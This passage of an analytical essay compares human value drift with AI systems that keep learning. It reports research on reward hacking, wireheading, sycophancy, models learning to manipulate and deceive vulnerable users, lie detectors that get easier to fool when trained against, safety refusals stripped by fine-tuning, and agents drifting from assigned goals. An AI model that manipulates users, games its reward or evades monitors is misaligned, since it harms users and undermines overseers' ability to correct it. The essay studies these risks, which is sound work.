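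Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the largest early survey of the problem in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they randomly selected 3,090 patients attending scheduled appointments at specialist centres in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about four impulse control disorders. A drug manufacturer supported the study. According to MDedge's report of the congress where the group first presented its results, 17% of patients on dopamine agonists had at least one of the disorders, compared with 7% of other patients. Compulsive buying affected 7.2% of patients on agonists and 2.9% of the others, binge eating 5.6% and 1.7%, compulsive sexual behaviour 4.4% and 1.7%, and pathological gambling 3.5% and 1.6%.

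A survey at a single point in time can't show whether the drug came before the gambling, and doctors may prescribe agonists to a different kind of patient. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018) dealt with the first problem in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* by following patients over time. All 411 patients were within five years of the start of their illness, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*. About 46% developed an impulse-control disorder within five years. The disorders were about four times as common among patients who had ever taken an agonist, though the uncertainty range ran from 1.8 to 10 times. Higher doses and longer treatment raised the risk. Corvol and colleagues found no strong link with levodopa, another Parkinson's medicine, which the body converts into dopamine.

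The 46% is consistent with Weintraub's 17% because it includes everyone who had a disorder at some time during five years, while Weintraub counted only those who had one when interviewed. Newer studies also differ in what they count. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found rates very close to Weintraub's among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% for those taking agonists and 6.9% for those not taking them. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, reported about 45%, but it also counted excessive hobbies and taking too much medication.

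The disease alone is unlikely to cause these addictions, because unmedicated Parkinson's patients have fewer addictions than other people, as Robinson and Berridge point out. Personality plays a part. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found that patients who developed these problems more often had an impulsive personality or earlier impulse-control problems, and that the risk rose with the dose of agonist.

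The best evidence that the drug causes the change is that the disorders in the study by Corvol and colleagues gradually went away after patients stopped taking the agonist. The study didn't randomly assign patients to stop, but when a problem grows with the dose and fades without the drug, the drug is probably causing it. The recovery fits less well with sensitization, which Robinson and Berridge describe as lasting for years. Perhaps a sensitized brain still needs the agonist to produce such strong urges.

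These patients show that a chemical change to the reward system can alter what adults are motivated to do, even adults who had settled habits and no wish to change. This isn't evidence that the drugs change everything people value. A man who gambles away his savings may still love his family and be horrified by what he is doing. He might also have had the urge before and lost some of his ability to resist it. Most patients on agonists had none of these disorders when Weintraub's group saw them.

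### Changes that look acceptable one at a time

A person's values can drift without anything interfering with their brain. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want anyone murdered. If he were instead offered a million dollars to take a pill that would move him only 1% of the way, he might well agree, since the money could do a lot of good and he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. But the pill would make him slightly less peaceful, so he would have slightly less reason to refuse the next offer.

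A made-up scale shows how he could end up in a state he would never have agreed to. Suppose that by his original values the first pill does 1 point of harm, the second 2, and so on up to 100 for the last, because each brings him closer to killing someone. The payment for each pill is worth 30 points to him. After losing some percentage of his pacifism, he discounts the harm by that percentage.

By the fiftieth pill he has lost 49%. His original self would have put the harm of this pill at 50 points, but he now puts it at 25.5 and takes the money. No pill ever looks worse to him than that, so he takes all hundred. He has received 3,000 points' worth of payments for what his original values would count as 5,050 points of harm. If he had kept judging by those values, he would have stopped at about the thirtieth pill.

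Drift can stop partway. If each payment is worth 20 points, he refuses the 28th pill, because even with his weakened values the harm looks slightly greater than the payment. With his original values, he would have stopped at about twenty pills. How far he drifts depends on how quickly the harm grows, how much his judgment weakens and how tempting the payments are.

In everyday life, a journalist might soften one headline to keep a source, then leave out an awkward detail, and after ten years be writing publicity for the source. No compromise is much worse than the one before, so comparing each with the last gives him no warning. The change becomes clear only when somebody compares his work from years apart, perhaps by reading him something he wrote when he started.

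Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) presents the case of a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he suspects that he will become more conservative. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

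In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to release him. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, as if the older one had no power to cancel it. The case is uncomfortable because the older man could have learned something. Perhaps he has seen land reform go badly, or has just got used to the idea of being rich. He may say that he has grown older and wiser, but as Byrnes notes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a cynic would say he is just calling whatever values he ended up with wise.

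Under either explanation, the husband would feel that he now sees the matter more clearly, so the feeling can't show which one is right. His wife could ask what changed his mind, whether he would have accepted that reason before he stood to gain by it, and whether people with nothing to gain find it convincing. Huck Finn would have failed a test based only on whether his new conduct agreed with his old principles, even though it was the principles that were wrong.

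### Choosing your own rewards and company

People have little control over what feels good to them at first, but much more over which situations they enter, and so over which of their desires grow stronger. If approval is as powerful a reward as Byrnes believes, people who choose their friends are also choosing whose approval will shape their desires.

Suppose a woman's old friends tease her about how much she drinks, so she starts spending her evenings with colleagues who drink as much as she does. Her drinking now brings laughter and company. She comes to care less about her health without ever deciding to, just by avoiding unpleasant evenings and repeating pleasant ones. A sign of this is that the people around someone change shortly before their values do, especially if the people who are gone used to object.

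Some people tamper with their reward system more directly. Robinson and Berridge describe Parkinson's patients who crave levodopa and take far more than their doctors prescribe, sometimes visiting several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. These patients don't necessarily like the drug more than other patients do. This may be the nearest medical parallel to wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal.

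Self-manipulation can also happen when people have few choices. The philosopher Jon Elster begins *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox's desire has unconsciously adjusted to what he can get. Learning from reward could produce such a preference, since wanting something out of reach is unpleasant and giving up the desire brings relief, but Elster's argument doesn't depend on that mechanism.

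An adaptive preference is hard to recognise because the person who has it may be content. A woman whose family never let her study may say sincerely that she has no interest in books. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the country, will probably still prefer it wherever she lives. If she prefers whichever one she is stuck in, her preference is probably adaptive. The most useful test is therefore to offer the missing option for long enough that the person can try it. Asking whether she is satisfied won't reveal much, because the adjustment itself produces satisfaction.

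That test is unreliable when trying something can change the preference it was supposed to reveal. Nobody should offer heroin to someone who is content without it to find out whether his abstinence is adaptive, and if he did try it, his later enthusiasm would be poor evidence that he had been missing out.

### Defences, and what they defend

The simplest defence is to avoid the experience altogether. Byrnes refuses to smoke because he expects he would like it and doesn't want to become someone who seeks it out. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. It works best when the danger is easy to recognise and the first exposure might be enough to start the change. A person who has never tried heroin can't be sure whether he would become addicted, so refusing the first dose is safer than relying on being able to refuse the tenth.

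Avoidance works less well against drift, which rarely has an obvious first step to avoid. People who foresee that their judgment will weaken can precommit, which means restricting their later choices while their judgment is still sound. Elster's standard example, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it, so he has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. Alexander similarly recommends that Gandhi fix a stopping point in advance, for instance at 95% of his original pacifism, while he still cares enough about peace to hold to it.

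Ulysses's arrangement has the advantage of being temporary. The crew untie him once the ship is past the island, so his old judgment governs only while he expects his new one to be unreliable. Parfit's Russian, however, tries to bind himself for life. His document would stop him from abandoning his ideals out of greed, but it would just as firmly stop him from changing his plan if evidence showed that the peasants would be better off with another. He could change it only with his wife's consent, and he has asked her to promise never to give it.

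Both men also depend on other people, who can often see what the person affected can't. A husband may notice that money is missing before his wife admits that her Parkinson's medicine has made her gamble. Friends can compare someone with the person they knew ten years ago. But other people are a reliable check only if they haven't changed in the same way and the person hasn't chosen them for their approval. The drinker's new colleagues will tell her that she is fine, and they will probably mean it. The wife in Parfit's example has a conflict of interest, because her own household would benefit from keeping the estates.

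These defences prevent new experiences or desires from taking control, and they work equally well whether the existing values are good or bad. Suppose a young slave owner in the 1830s hears that people who spend time with abolitionists tend to start doubting slavery. He regards such doubts as weakness, so he declines abolitionists' invitations, much as Byrnes declines cigarettes. He puts his plantation into a trust whose terms forbid freeing anyone, and he makes his brother promise to enforce them even if he later pleads for the slaves' release. At fifty, having come to know some of the slaves well, he does plead for their release, but his brother keeps the promise, as the Russian's wife would keep hers.

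## Test an AI that goes on learning from reward

The slave owner with the trust made sure that his later sympathy couldn't change anything. Some AI researchers want the opposite for machines, so that people's distress changes both what a system does and what it is rewarded for. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the case for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

### A reward function that people can correct

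David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think that AI trained mainly on human writing and human judgments will run out of things to learn. An expert rating a proposed experiment can reward only ideas they already appreciate. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn for months or years from what happens after they act. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be the user's exam results. They call these rewards grounded because they measure the consequences of an action rather than someone's guess about them.

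They propose adjusting the reward function while the agent works. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network would choose which measurements count and combine them into a single number, the reward, which the agent would learn to increase. The user would occasionally report how satisfied she was, and her answers would retrain the network to choose measurements that left her satisfied.

Suppose the assistant pushes her to walk so much that she sleeps badly. She complains, the reward function gives sleep more weight, and the advice changes. A frozen assistant would go on recommending long walks until its developer retrained it. Silver and Sutton make the same argument about the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. People would show concern long before that point, and their concern could change the reward function. Silver and Sutton add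 that a fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, for instance during a pandemic. They also point out that real-world trials take time, which may slow down any self-improving AI.

They also admit that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In the rule V ← V + α(r − V), they want to repair r when it has produced the wrong V. This depends on people noticing the harm while they can still undo it, and on their complaints reaching the reward function unaltered.

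### Specification gaming

Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with much of the essay but thinks its safety plan would fail, because a capable learner pursues whatever the reward function scores highly, which may differ from what its designer intended.

One of his examples is a fitness assistant rewarded for the number of steps a wearable tracker records. The designer wants the user to walk more. At first the assistant suggests an evening walk, the count rises by, say, 3,000, and such suggestions become more likely, as the designer intended. But attaching the tracker to a paint shaker might add 100,000 steps in a night. Because the reward depends only on the count, learning would strengthen this trick far more than it strengthened the suggestions to walk. An assistant that can plan ahead could work out the trick without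 first discovering it by accident.

The designer could respond by making the user's complaints part of the reward. Byrnes answers that a powerful enough agent could then score higher by forcing the user to give good feedback, or by changing her so that she complains less. With a goal like "help me learn Spanish over the next five years", it could bribe the examiner. It could also gather money and copy itself in case this proved useful.

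Silver and Sutton's two-level design is meant to deal with a badly chosen reward. Byrnes pictures the reward as a mixture of a hundred measurements, with human feedback setting how much each one counts. He argues that a good method of choosing between mixtures doesn't help if every possible mixture would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, and he calls the range of mixtures "a 100-dimensional snake pit". In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that the human feedback could also be the agent's overall objective. Byrnes replies that the agent would then gain directly by controlling the feedback.

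Giving an agent short-term goals might help. An agent that only has to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seize power, but it also can't make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want from it. Byrnes thinks this is too much to give up. He also doesn't trust a plan to unplug agents that misbehave, because it would pit people against ever more capable opponents.

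His examples assume an agent that can overpower its user, so they don't show that feedback can't correct weaker systems, such as a fitness app. In the comments on Byrnes's article, a reader suggested that companies might have to solve specification gaming anyway to make AI extremely capable. Byrnes expected developers to keep fixing cheating they could see, such as a model lying about its work. Another reader thought these fixes would work in every case developers tried and then fail in more extreme ones. If that reader is right, years of successful corrections would be weak evidence that correction will work on the first system able to control who corrects it.

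Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that later generations have so far been able to repair the mistakes of earlier ones, and worried that AI would soon make some mistakes permanent. Trial and error is a reasonable way to improve a fitness plan, where an error means a bad week, but it is a poor way to find out whether an agent will let people switch it off, because if it won't, they may be unable to correct it.

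### Wireheading

Specification gaming can happen while the reward signal works as designed, whereas in wireheading the system takes control of the signal. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It will probably learn to seek button presses, and it may game the specification by pushing people aside to press the button itself. It would be wireheading if the robot opened the wall and joined the wires behind the button, so that the reward arrived without a press.

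A robot that understands the wiring won't necessarily want to do this. It judges plans by its present value function, which earlier button presses have shaped, and that function may rate wrecking the button as a bad idea. Byrnes compares this with a person who knows exactly how cocaine works and still doesn't want any. But if the robot joins the wires once, perhaps while repairing the wall, the reward will make it value joining wires more, which gives it a reason to do it again. A frozen robot could make the same mistake, but the reward wouldn't change its values.

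Critics of this view doubt that a system would stay focused on the button. As it got smarter, it might care about things closer and closer to the reward itself. Human behavior doesn't settle the question, because people avoid some drugs and become addicted to others.

Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one. In *Reward Function Design* he suggests that human social drives differ from most rewards in reinforcement learning textbooks because they depend partly on what a person is thinking, which is how shame can stop a secret plan to cheat. Building such a reward function would require a method of reading an AI's thoughts reliably enough to reward or punish them, and the AI might then learn to think in ways that the method misjudged.

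### How a system can gain by changing its user

An AI may be able to get better feedback without threatening anyone, by making its users easier to please. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when this would increase its reward.

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning scores an action with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action a can change both the world and θ. Leaving out the state of the world, a system that learns from people's reactions as they happen tries to maximise:

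R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

The person judges each action with the mind they have at that moment. A recommendation system that counts clicks works roughly like this, because each click reflects the user as they are when they click, including any changes in them since the system started.

In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives each showing +100. The table shows the total scores, with each step at which the AI leaves him alone counted as 0.

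| Number of showings | Total by Bob's values at each moment | Total by his original values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead gets the most reward by converting Bob. It doesn't need any interest in conspiracy theories or any wish to deceive him. It treats his preferences like any other part of the world that affects its total reward.

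The result holds more generally. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible states of mind, where only one action moves them from the first to the second, and the move is irreversible. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step in the second state than by leaving the person as they were, then over a long enough period the strategy that earns the most reward always includes the change, even if the initial loss is enormous. A change that loses 10,000 points and then gains one extra point a step makes up the loss after 10,000 steps. Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue goals for months or years, which would give them plenty of time to recover such a loss.

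Planning over a shorter period prevents some manipulation but not all of it. Clickbait raises clicks immediately but erodes users' trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead might not.

Another obvious remedy is to record what Bob wants at the start and score everything by that:

R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₀) + R(a₂; θ₀) + …

This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the system's best strategy is to keep him believing them, and to win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has maintained his beliefs, he will probably ask for more of the same. A fixed reward function has the same weakness as any frozen value, even when the agent optimizing it is still learning.

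Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including these two. Each one either encouraged influence that people might reasonably object to or was too cautious to be practical. For instance, one objective allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI, so in Bob's case the AI would do nothing.

Bob is an invented case with numbers chosen for convenience, and the mathematics doesn't show whether a change is bad. The same scores could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues recognise this, and note that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. The example does show that rising satisfaction is poor evidence that a system is serving its users well, because changing what they want would produce the same rise.

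### What happened when developers rewarded approval

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Among other changes, the April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers.

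The new version became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of this feedback or publish a measure of the model's sycophancy.

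OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI did not yet have a specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

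The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day and was possible because OpenAI still had the older weights, unchanged. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a company could release nine more versions in two days, each trained on reactions to the one before.

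OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help with flattery, which people may tire of, but it may not help with Bob, who is very satisfied over the long term.

A controlled experiment found worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

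That makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an inspector who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has about a 36% chance of missing the vulnerable users entirely. With 100 users, the chance is still 13%. Average satisfaction would reveal even less. Williams and Carroll also caution against two remedies that may seem promising: continuing safety training alongside the feedback, and having another model filter out problematic answers.

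The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate users from approval alone. Because the users were simulated, it can't show how often real people would reward manipulation. Together with the GPT-4o episode, the experiment is good evidence against using users' approval as the main reward for a system that gives personal advice.

Programming has firmer standards, since code either runs or fails. But a product like Cursor's still needs a measurable proxy for good work, such as whether users keep an edit. If the model loses points when users reject its code but not when it writes none, it can protect its score by asking questions whenever a task looks difficult, and users might not complain much about careful questions. The rate of rejected edits would fall even if the model was finishing less work, so the developer would need to track both.

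### When the job supplies the reward

Developers already use reinforcement learning before release, and specification gaming can occur then too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a developer can curate this training by removing tasks that reward bad behaviour and adding examples of the conduct it wants. If training continues after release, the model learns from whatever work customers assign, and nobody has selected that work for its effect on the model's character.

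The article compares this with what jobs do to people. Someone paid by the billed hour may become less honest about time, and someone who sells for a living may get better at manipulation. Their employers want only the billed hours or the sales. An AI that learned on such a job would be rewarded for the same results, and it could move towards whatever kind of agent achieves them.

In a mild example from 2026, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. The agent was doing what its user wanted, but the teacher, who would have objected, had no influence on the reward. The same problem would arise in other work wherever the people harmed by an action have no way to score it.

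A system with a lasting memory could also be changed by its own conclusions. An agent that keeps finding that honesty conflicts with helpfulness might decide that one of them always comes first. If its memory lasts only for a single chat, that decision disappears when the chat ends. A system that saves its conclusions could apply the decision from then on, and if many copies share a memory or a set of weights, one copy's conclusion could reach them all. Some of these changes would be improvements, as when a person extends their concern to animals. The article proposes, among other things, small amounts of character training, which rewards the model for the intended personality, before each new version is released. That would add some curated lessons back to what the model learns from, though the GPT-4o episode shows that a new reward can weaken an older one that was working.

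The learning phase can be dangerous even when a developer controls it, because an agent that learns by acting has to act before its training is finished. An agent that never stops learning stays in that phase for as long as it runs.

### How quickly further training can remove a safeguard

Further training can damage a model's values even when the reward is unrelated to them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023 that refused every request in a standard set of harmful ones. They trained it with ten passes over ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%, even though safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples.

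Zheng and colleagues then reversed the damage. They took ten harmful requests, had the original model write refusals, and trained the damaged model on those. The score went back up to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model what to refuse from scratch. They concluded that it had kept that knowledge but stopped applying it.

They tested this idea with invented biographies. A model learned facts about 100,000 fictional people and then answered questions about them almost perfectly. When they began training it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions dropped to about 10% within 150 training steps. Yet after a refresher on half of the old questions, it could answer nearly all of the other half. Keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed, so that only the higher ones learned, raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried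 that didn't store old data reached at most 22%.

These results suggest that a developer with the original model and a few good examples may be able to restore lost safety training quickly. But if a released model keeps learning, a monthly test could miss a failure that began after ten examples. The attack was deliberate, and the obedient model's failure was easy to measure. A model that still refused crude requests but had become slightly more willing to mislead people would be harder to diagnose, and nobody would know which ten examples to use to repair it.

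### Is drift like entropy?

Some researchers suspect that a system which keeps changing will eventually lose good values, whatever its reward. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, examine an argument for this based on entropy. A warm pot in a cold room cools down because there are far more ways for heat to spread out than to stay in the pot. Good values are also a very particular arrangement, so random changes to a system's weights or memory might spoil them. Developers can correct this drift, much as a burner can keep the pot warm, until the system changes in a way that their tests don't detect.

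Clymer and colleagues raise a good objection to this. Developers will correct any bad values they can see, so a system would have to drift into bad values that stay hidden, and those are also a very specific arrangement. The argument for drift works only if there are many more ways to be secretly bad than to be good, if small changes can turn good values into secretly bad ones without hurting performance, and if long training tends to produce whichever kind of values can arise in the most ways. Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested these claims.

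The evidence they have is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can remove safety training, and other researchers have seen agents' goals shift during long tasks. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that had no training in honesty or harmlessness, mostly produced benign reasoning. The bad behaviour they had seen seemed to come from characters in the training text or from habits that reward had strengthened, not from goals that a model had reached by chance. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents but could become true of stronger ones.

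The comparison with heat also leaves out selection. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 AI agents, each with its own chance of going bad at every step. Some would show it and others would hide it. Whenever an agent visibly went bad, the simulation replaced it with a good one whose tendencies came from the agents still present. Agents that drifted quickly soon disappeared, so the population became more stable and the share of good agents fell more and more slowly. How much damage built up before the population stabilized depended on how many very stable agents it started with.

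A simpler calculation than theirs shows how well selection has to work. Suppose that a fraction d of the good systems goes bad each month, and that inspectors miss a fraction m of these and replace the rest with good ones. If the missed ones are never caught, the share of good systems after n months is (1 − dm)ⁿ. With d at 10% and m at 1%, 89% are still good after ten years. Halving either number raises this to 94%. But if the systems get better at hiding and inspectors miss half, only 54% are good after one year, and almost none are after ten. Even moderate drift is therefore dangerous in systems that hide it well, though fast drift is tolerable if inspectors catch nearly all of it.

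Using a lie detector in training can make it less effective. In another simulation, Clymer and colleagues trained a model with a lie detector as part of its reward. Each time the detector raised an alarm, training made the model slightly better behaved but also made the detector slightly easier to fool. False alarms only made it easier to fool. Over time the detector overestimated how good the model was, and small random pushes towards bad values could build up undetected. The simulation had only four adjustable numbers, and in a real model, learning to fool the detector might also damage useful abilities, so training would discourage it. Still, real experiments have found that lie detectors become less effective when developers train against them.

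A developer who lets a system keep learning should therefore have at least one check that never feeds into its reward. If the system fails that check, going back to an earlier version is less likely to make the check unreliable than training the system until it passes. But a developer who keeps discarding versions that fail will eventually be left with one that passes, either because its values are good or because the check can't detect what is wrong with them.

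## Test whether a frozen model stays as it was

If a developer stops updating a model's weights at release, further training can't make the model drift. Its behaviour may still change, because a language model's answers depend on the text it is reading as well as on its weights. In a long job, or in a product with memory, much of that text is written after the tests.

### What a fixed version makes possible

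When a model's weights are fixed, people use the same model that testers examined. If a government institute spends six weeks trying and failing to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, that result still applies to the same weights five months later. Every copy also has the same weights, so if a customer in Oslo finds that the model invents legal cases, a customer in Lima can expect the same fault.

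Freezing a model also helps investigators reproduce its faults. If a pharmacist reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, asking the question again may produce a different answer, because a language model's output is partly random. But an engineer with the same weights, settings and preceding text can repeat the question a thousand times and count how often the dangerous dose appears. If the weights had changed since the complaint, its absence would be weak evidence about the model the pharmacist used.

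Finally, the developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Developers can save versions of a continually learning model too, but restoring one discards everything useful the model has learned since.

### How an evaluation goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain what happens to test results if a model's weights change during use. Testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. After release, it learns from whether users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

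Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses, often saying they are professionals testing a system. Many are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that giving way usually satisfies people. It may even learn to recognise testers by their formal, systematic questions and be more careful with them than with anyone else. Although nobody has attacked CodeBot, the original report is now wrong about its skills and its refusals, and a new round of tests might not reveal this.

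CodeBot is an invented case, so it isn't evidence of how quickly an evaluation would go out of date. Zheng and colleagues removed a model's refusals with ten examples, but they set out to do so. A developer could also test every update before release, as Cursor does. That helps, though tests short enough to run every few hours can hardly be as thorough as weeks of expert probing.

Outsiders usually can't check a developer's claim that a version is fixed. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough for a user to tell whether a safety test applied to the version answering their questions. One model, DeepSeek V3, behaved differently depending on which access point served it, and outsiders couldn't tell why from the public record. A host can change a model's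 standing instructions or filters without changing its weights.

### Drift during a long job

At each step of a job, a language model reads the text of the session so far, including its own earlier actions, and predicts what comes next. If an agent has bought oil shares fifty times, the session reads like the record of someone who buys oil shares, and another purchase fits it well.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by telling an agent in a simulated investment firm to pursue one goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. They then showed it news and emails favouring another goal, such as profit, but none of the messages ordered it to change its goal. They measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget spent on stocks that served its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored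 0.2.

The study tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each setting. Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when a plain instruction set profit as the goal and the messages favoured low emissions. With the goals reversed, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift was considerably lower when the instruction told the agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other.

That instruction helped less when an agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. The agents generally drifted more by keeping old investments than by making bad new ones.

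To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction couldn't explain much of it. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

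Newer models did better, but some continued to drift when they took over from a model that had already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with models from 2025, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

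A model's own history could have the same effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instruction to tell it to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. A test that always starts with an empty session would miss both failures.

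In all of these experiments the goal came from an instruction, and Arike and colleagues say they did not study goals acquired in training. The models' trained values may have caused some of the drift, since the most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. Menon and colleagues also used a simulated emergency room, where the instructions put insured patients first and the pressure to abandon them came partly from patients dying. An agent that moved the sickest patients to the front would count as having drifted, although most people would think more highly of it. These scores measure whether an agent keeps to its task, so a change in them isn't evidence that its values have changed.

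Very long jobs can also fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovers. These failures aren't clearly linked to running out of space for the session's text. When the space does run out, many systems summarise the earlier text, and the summary may drop a safety rule that hasn't mattered yet. An agent told on Monday never to delete customer records could have lost that instruction by Thursday, when it needs to free up storage.

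### Drift away from the trained character

A chatbot's helpful manner is one of many characters that its weights allow it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play characters from a list of 275, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average pattern for these characters from the pattern for the usual assistant. This gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could measure how far a model had moved from its normal character.

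They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and another AI playing a user, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing. They moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or pressed the models about their own nature. In a separate conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts in a distressed simulated user.

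Distance from the assistant character correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to the next question. The particular character also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. The meaning of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. The model may therefore be responding to a conversation that has become more intense, and a practical question might bring it back.

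Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the movement without changing the weights. While the model is answering, they adjust its internal activity h by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the rule raises activity at 3 to 5 by adding 2v and leaves activity at 7 unchanged. In two of the models, the rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on requests that used a character as cover, with no loss on four tests of ability.

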